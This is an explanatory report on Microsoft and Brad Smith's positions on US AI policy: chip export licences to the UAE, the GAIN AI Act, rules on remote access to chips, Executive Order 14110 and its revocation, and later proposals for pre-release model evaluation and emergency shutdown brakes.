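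Microsoft has no known comment on the programme, though it may have filed one or left the matter to a trade association. No approved package involving Microsoft was publicly known as of early December 2026. There is little public evidence of what the programme has delivered.

Microsoft needed government licences to export chips to the UAE, and obtained them from both the Biden and Trump administrations. In November 2025, Microsoft wrote that the licences granted under Biden had let it accumulate computing power in the country equal to 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips. In September 2025, the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, in the form of Nvidia's newer GB300 processors, which would almost quadruple Microsoft's computing power there.

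Microsoft said it was the first company to receive such licences for the UAE under Trump that year, and described their conditions as "updated and stringent technology safeguards". Its binding agreement with G42, the Emirati AI company in which it invested $1.5 billion, also covers cybersecurity, export controls and checks on customers. This arrangement closely resembles the system Smith had recommended in February, with large shipments to a friendly country subject to security conditions.

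Smith told CNBC that Microsoft was "very grateful" to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, according to Windows Central. The company wanted the exports to go further, and Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* reports that it saw the approval as a beginning. Smith's thanks are the closest Microsoft came to publicly praising the administration's export policy after July 2025. But he was thanking Lutnick for particular licences, which cannot be attributed to the plan because Biden's officials had also approved shipments.

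### The GAIN AI Act

In the autumn of 2025, Microsoft took a position less welcome to the White House. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to satisfy American demand before selling advanced chips to countries of concern, including China. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill, which put them at odds with Nvidia, their main supplier of AI chips.

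The advocacy group ARI made the supporters' case in its *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025). It argued that sales to China hurt the United States when chips are short, and that the bill placed no restrictions on sales to other countries. Under the bill, Microsoft, which buys these chips in enormous numbers, would have gotten priority over Chinese customers.

Microsoft would also have benefited from an exemption that made it easier to supply its own data centres abroad. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic favoured the exemption, which would let "trusted entities" export chips without a government licence. It fits Smith's February argument well, since it would reward secure operators and direct the restrictions at China.

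Opponents thought the bill would damage the American chip industry. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill covered even older chips that posed no threat to national security. David Sacks and other White House officials told Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, that it would have limited effect because the Commerce Department already regulated chip exports.

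The evidence that Microsoft supported the act comes from press reports. Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China* reports that Reuters could not immediately verify the Journal's story and that Microsoft did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. No public statement by Microsoft on the act has been found. Congress left the act out of the annual defence bill it passed that December.

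The administration then relaxed some controls on China itself. From 15 January 2026, officials would review sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, rather than presume that they would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* notes that exporters had to certify that there was enough supply in the United States. That requirement resembles the GAIN AI Act's main idea, but the policy also made sales to China possible, which was unexpected given the plan's language about denying adversaries advanced computing power.

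### Chinese customers in foreign data centres

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing power over the internet from a data centre in another country. AI Law Wiki had noted that such remote access could fall within the security concerns in the AI Action Plan. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to restrict such access. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

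The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 2,400 A100 chips. Microsoft's September 2025 licences for the UAE covered about 25 times that amount, but the threshold counts only computing power that serves the restricted customers.

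BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and balance work as one system. The rule also applies when an operator later changes how it uses chips it already has. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Microsoft might therefore have to find out who ultimately owns its large customers abroad or separate the machines that serve Chinese companies.

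The same rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but it added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. In February 2025, Smith had named Singapore and Indonesia as friends that deserved better treatment. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. The exemption spares Microsoft much of the burden that local competitors still face, and Microsoft has no cap on how many chips it can send to the five countries.

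Microsoft had made no known public response to the remote-access rule by early December 2026. In July, Smith had criticised Washington over abrupt export-control moves against Anthropic and OpenAI (Stan, 2026, *Brad Smith*), but that dispute was about AI models and came four months before the rule. The company can submit comments to BIS until 19 January 2027.

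## Where did Microsoft stand on Executive Order 14110 and its revocation?

Microsoft welcomed Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI safety, in October 2023. At the time, the company wanted Congress to go further and license the developers of the most capable models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Brad Smith praised Trump's earlier AI policy that month but did not mention licences or Biden's order. In 2026 Smith criticised the administration for regulating AI without clear rules, and by October he was again calling for governments to check powerful models before release.

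### What the order required

Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. A company developing a "dual-use foundation model", a general-purpose model powerful enough to pose serious security risks, had to tell the government about the model's training, who held its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and how the company protected them from theft. Above all, the company had to share the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or help with something dangerous, such as designing a biological weapon.

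The duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. No publicly known model had reached the general threshold when Biden signed the order.

Microsoft also had duties as a cloud company. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity. The order also required the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. The department did so in January 2024 but had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

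A developer had to report its test results, but it did not need a licence to release the model, and officials gained no new power to stop a release if the results were alarming.

Much of the rest of the order applied to federal agencies, which had to appoint AI officers, write guidelines and in some cases propose regulations, as the law firm Wiley explained in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). As a result, the president's budget office issued a memorandum in March 2024 on how agencies should manage the risks of the AI they use, and another that October on how they should buy it.

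### What Microsoft wanted in 2023

In May 2023, five months before Biden signed the order, Smith asked him for an executive order that resembled part of it. Smith's proposal would have required agencies that buy AI tools to follow a risk management framework (CNN, 2023). The same day, he called for a new federal agency to oversee AI and for licences for companies working with the most advanced models, according to *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (Kahn, 2023). IBM opposed a new agency, arguing that existing regulators should handle AI because they understood their own industries.

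Smith (2023) gave the fullest version of the licensing proposal in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, his written testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 12 September. He was responding to a framework for AI legislation by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, which he called "a strong and positive step". Smith thought most AI models needed no new legislation because they performed narrow tasks such as translation. But he said the risks of the most capable models were too important to address "through self-regulation alone".

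A developer of such a model might have to notify the government before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities, and let internal and external experts test the model before release. Smith also wanted licences for the data centres that run these models. To qualify, operators would have to meet security standards and know who their customers were.

Smith separately proposed requiring developers of AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, to build in a "safety brake" that could shut the system down. The licensed data centre would provide a second brake if the first failed. Smith compared this to the brake that catches a falling lift. He compared licensing to aircraft certification, telling the senators that a new Boeing needs a safety certificate before an airline can buy it, according to KUOW's *Microsoft president asks Congress for AI regulation*.

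Licensing would have suited Microsoft better than many of its competitors because the company already ran secure data centres and could afford the testing. The costs would have been harder for a start-up to bear. Smith acknowledged that Congress would have to consider the effect on open-source models, whose developers cannot control who uses them after release. Microsoft's commercial interest in licensing does not show that he was insincere about the risks.

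When Biden signed the order on 30 October, Smith wrote on social media that it was "another critical step forward in the governance of AI technology". The White House (2023) reproduced the post in a list of endorsements. Smith said the order built on the voluntary safety commitments that Microsoft and other companies had made to Biden that summer and complemented work by the G7 group of large democracies. He also looked forward to helping the government use AI to cut costs and improve services, work in which Microsoft has a commercial interest.

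Smith welcomed the order more warmly than Google did. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, Alphabet, said only that the company was reviewing the order and was confident its practices would align with it. But Smith did not mention the order's most contested requirement, the duty to report test results. His post is therefore good evidence that Microsoft supported the order as a whole and weaker evidence that it supported that requirement.

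### What the revocation undid

Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office, along with many of Biden's other orders and actions. Wiley told its clients that the move had been expected for months. The revocation ended Biden's instruction that developers report their test results. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 that would require quarterly reports, but had not completed it.

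The revocation did not automatically cancel what agencies had already done under the order. In Executive Order 14179, signed three days later, Trump told them to review that work and to suspend or change whatever conflicted with his new policy. The Office of Management and Budget replaced both of its memoranda on AI in April 2025.

Some of what Microsoft had praised in 2023 did not depend on Biden's order. The companies had made their voluntary commitments before it. A 2020 law required NIST to write its risk framework, and Trump could not repeal that law by executive order. Congress had not passed the licensing system Smith wanted, so the revocation did not affect that either.

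On his first day in office, Trump also left in place two orders that Biden had signed in January 2025, on AI infrastructure and on cybersecurity. The infrastructure order provided for data centres on federal land. Trump revoked it in July 2025, in the data-centre order he signed alongside the AI Action Plan, but kept the idea of using federal land.

### Smith's statements around the revocation

On 3 January 2025, 17 days before the revocation, Smith published *The golden opportunity for American AI*, an essay about the next four years, on Microsoft's blog. He praised Trump's 2019 executive order on AI, saying it had "rightly focused" on research funding and on access to government data and computing, and called its attention to skills "prescient". He did not mention Executive Order 14110, but he asked Trump to build on "the best AI steps" of the previous four years in international diplomacy,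 including the work of the G7.

Smith also warned against slowing the country's private sector "with heavy-handed regulations". He was probably thinking at least as much about export limits on chips as about the safety reports required by Biden's order. The warning ends a passage about competing with China in foreign markets, and in the next sentence Smith says that the country "instead needs a pragmatic export control policy". Ten days later, the Biden administration announced new limits on chip exports in the AI Diffusion Rule.

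He praised the 2019 order again at the World Economic Forum in Davos later that month. GZERO Media's *Trump's early action on AI* quotes him saying that Trump had "an opportunity to bring even more energy" to its priorities. GZERO held the discussion in partnership with Microsoft, and its short summary does not mention the order that Trump had just revoked.

Smith's written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in May does not mention the revocation either. Smith commended several of Trump's new orders, on permitting technology, skilled trades and AI education. He also called the budget office's two new memoranda, which had replaced those written under Biden's order, "encouraging" because they emphasised removing barriers to innovation and buying American AI. This praise is the closest Smith came to a view on the revocation, but it is weak evidence of one, since Microsoft could have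 liked the new purchasing policy without having objected to the old one.

Microsoft did not say in any of these statements whether it approved of the revocation, though it may have done so elsewhere. It had obvious reasons not to challenge a new president over an order he had promised to repeal or criticize an order it had publicly welcomed.

### Did Microsoft change its position?

On one reading, Microsoft supported binding rules while a president who favoured them was in office and stopped supporting them when he left. The best evidence for this is that licensing was central to Smith's testimony in September 2023 but absent from his testimony in May 2025, although both hearings were about what Congress should do on AI. The March 2025 submission, with its preference for voluntary, industry-led standards, also supports this reading.

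Reporters at the May hearing noticed a change across the industry. Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) described Microsoft, OpenAI and two other companies as pressing for "minimal regulation and maximum government support". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, also wrote that the four executives wanted a hands-off approach, but the most striking reversal he described was that of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman had asked for regulation two years earlier and now said that requiring developers to have their systems vetted before release would be "disastrous".

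When Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether NIST needed to set standards, Altman said "I don't think we need it", while Smith said yes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). Smith added that standards usually start elsewhere and that NIST is where they "go to be adopted". Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, had opened the hearing by attacking Biden's order and the many companies that had "foolishly" supported such rules. Smith had been one of the supporters. In his opening remarks, he agreed with Cruz about innovation and adoption but neither defended nor criticised the order.

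Smith's answer to Cantwell supports a second reading, that Microsoft kept the same basic preferences but changed its emphasis. In both 2023 and 2025, Smith favoured recognised standards, secure data centres and rules that foreign governments would accept too. He already thought in 2023 that existing laws were enough for most uses of AI.

The second reading explains Smith's support for NIST, but it doesn't easily explain why Microsoft stopped asking for licensing. For a developer, a legal duty to obtain a licence is very different from a voluntary standard, and Smith had said in 2023 that voluntary measures were not enough for the most capable models. Microsoft therefore changed its position in substance when it stopped asking for the licence. It is less certain that Trump's election caused the change, because it is unclear exactly when Microsoft stopped.

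### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for the government to review new models before release. *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the order explicitly avoided a licensing system. The same month, the Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide, citing a cybersecurity risk. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to limit early access to its GPT-5.6 models to partners the government had vetted.

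Both restrictions were short. Fable 5 was available again in early July, and OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. But the government had treated two similar companies differently and published no standard for either case. It had not said who counted as a "trusted partner" or which models it would want to examine next. Legal experts doubted that the action against Anthropic would have survived in court, because Congress had not designed export controls for models that people around the world use over the internet.

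Smith told Nolan in an interview published that day that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules", and complained that "without rules, businesses can't plan". Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, so sudden restrictions on either company could affect its investments and the models it offers to customers.

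Smith said government officials were right to act on an urgent security risk and had turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable voluntarily. He thought the problem was that they had no other regulatory tool. He did not think they had meant to cut off foreigners in particular, though many European politicians did. He still wanted foreign customers to have more assurance that they would keep their access to American technology, as he had also argued when he opposed the chip caps in 2025.

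Smith wanted the government to assess frontier models, the most advanced ones, before release and to have proper tools for doing so. He told Nolan that the government should not be "heavy-handed" but needed enough authority to act when necessary. He had also used "heavy-handed" in January 2025, but this time he was asking for more regulation than the government had formally adopted. He did not say whether the assessment should be compulsory, which agency should carry it out, or what should happen to a model that failed.

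### The administration's approach and Smith's October proposals

Nolan's article includes no response from the administration. The administration's later actions are a better guide to its views, although they were not a reply to Smith. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check them and a board committee to read the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump said the companies "understand that they have to self-police" and called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" into law.

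Microsoft was not among the signatories. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It is unclear whether the White House invited Microsoft to sign, so its absence does not show that it was protesting.

Smith was more explicit in a BBC interview released on 11 October. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*, reports that he called voluntary pledges such as the accord a good step but no longer enough. He wanted an emergency brake for AI that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure, both at the company running the model and in the cloud that hosts it. He also wanted a law requiring companies to tell the victims when a rogue AI agent breaks into their systems, much as companies already report data breaches.

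Smith considered his most important proposal to be that government evaluators sign off frontier models before release. He pointed out that governments already inspect milk and certify passenger aircraft. Satya Nadella supported part of this in a post on X, writing that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task. Sunil (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith calls for global AI safety rules*, interpreted the post as a challenge to Trump's preference for self-regulation, because Nadella also argued for stronger industry standards. However, standards written by industry might not be binding, so Nadella's position was milder than Smith's.

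Smith thought Britain should lead because its AI Security Institute was the best in the world at testing models. The institute gets early access to models through voluntary agreements with developers, so it lacks the power to approve or refuse them, which Smith's proposal would require. He also thought the US government would listen to Britain more readily than to the EU, whose AI Act many American politicians dislike.

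Apart from the duty to notify victims, these were largely Smith's proposals of September 2023, including the second brake in the cloud and the comparison with aircraft. They came less than two weeks after Trump had praised self-policing, which suggests that Microsoft doesn't simply say what the president wants to hear. But its position doesn't seem to have been perfectly steady either, because Smith had left compulsory checks out of his 2025 testimony, when Congress asked him how to win the AI race. Microsoft seems to have set its licensing ideas aside rather than abandoned them. In October, Smith said the matter was urgent because AI was moving "faster than the speed of safety". Public fear of AI had also grown by then, which made it easier for a large company to ask for regulation.
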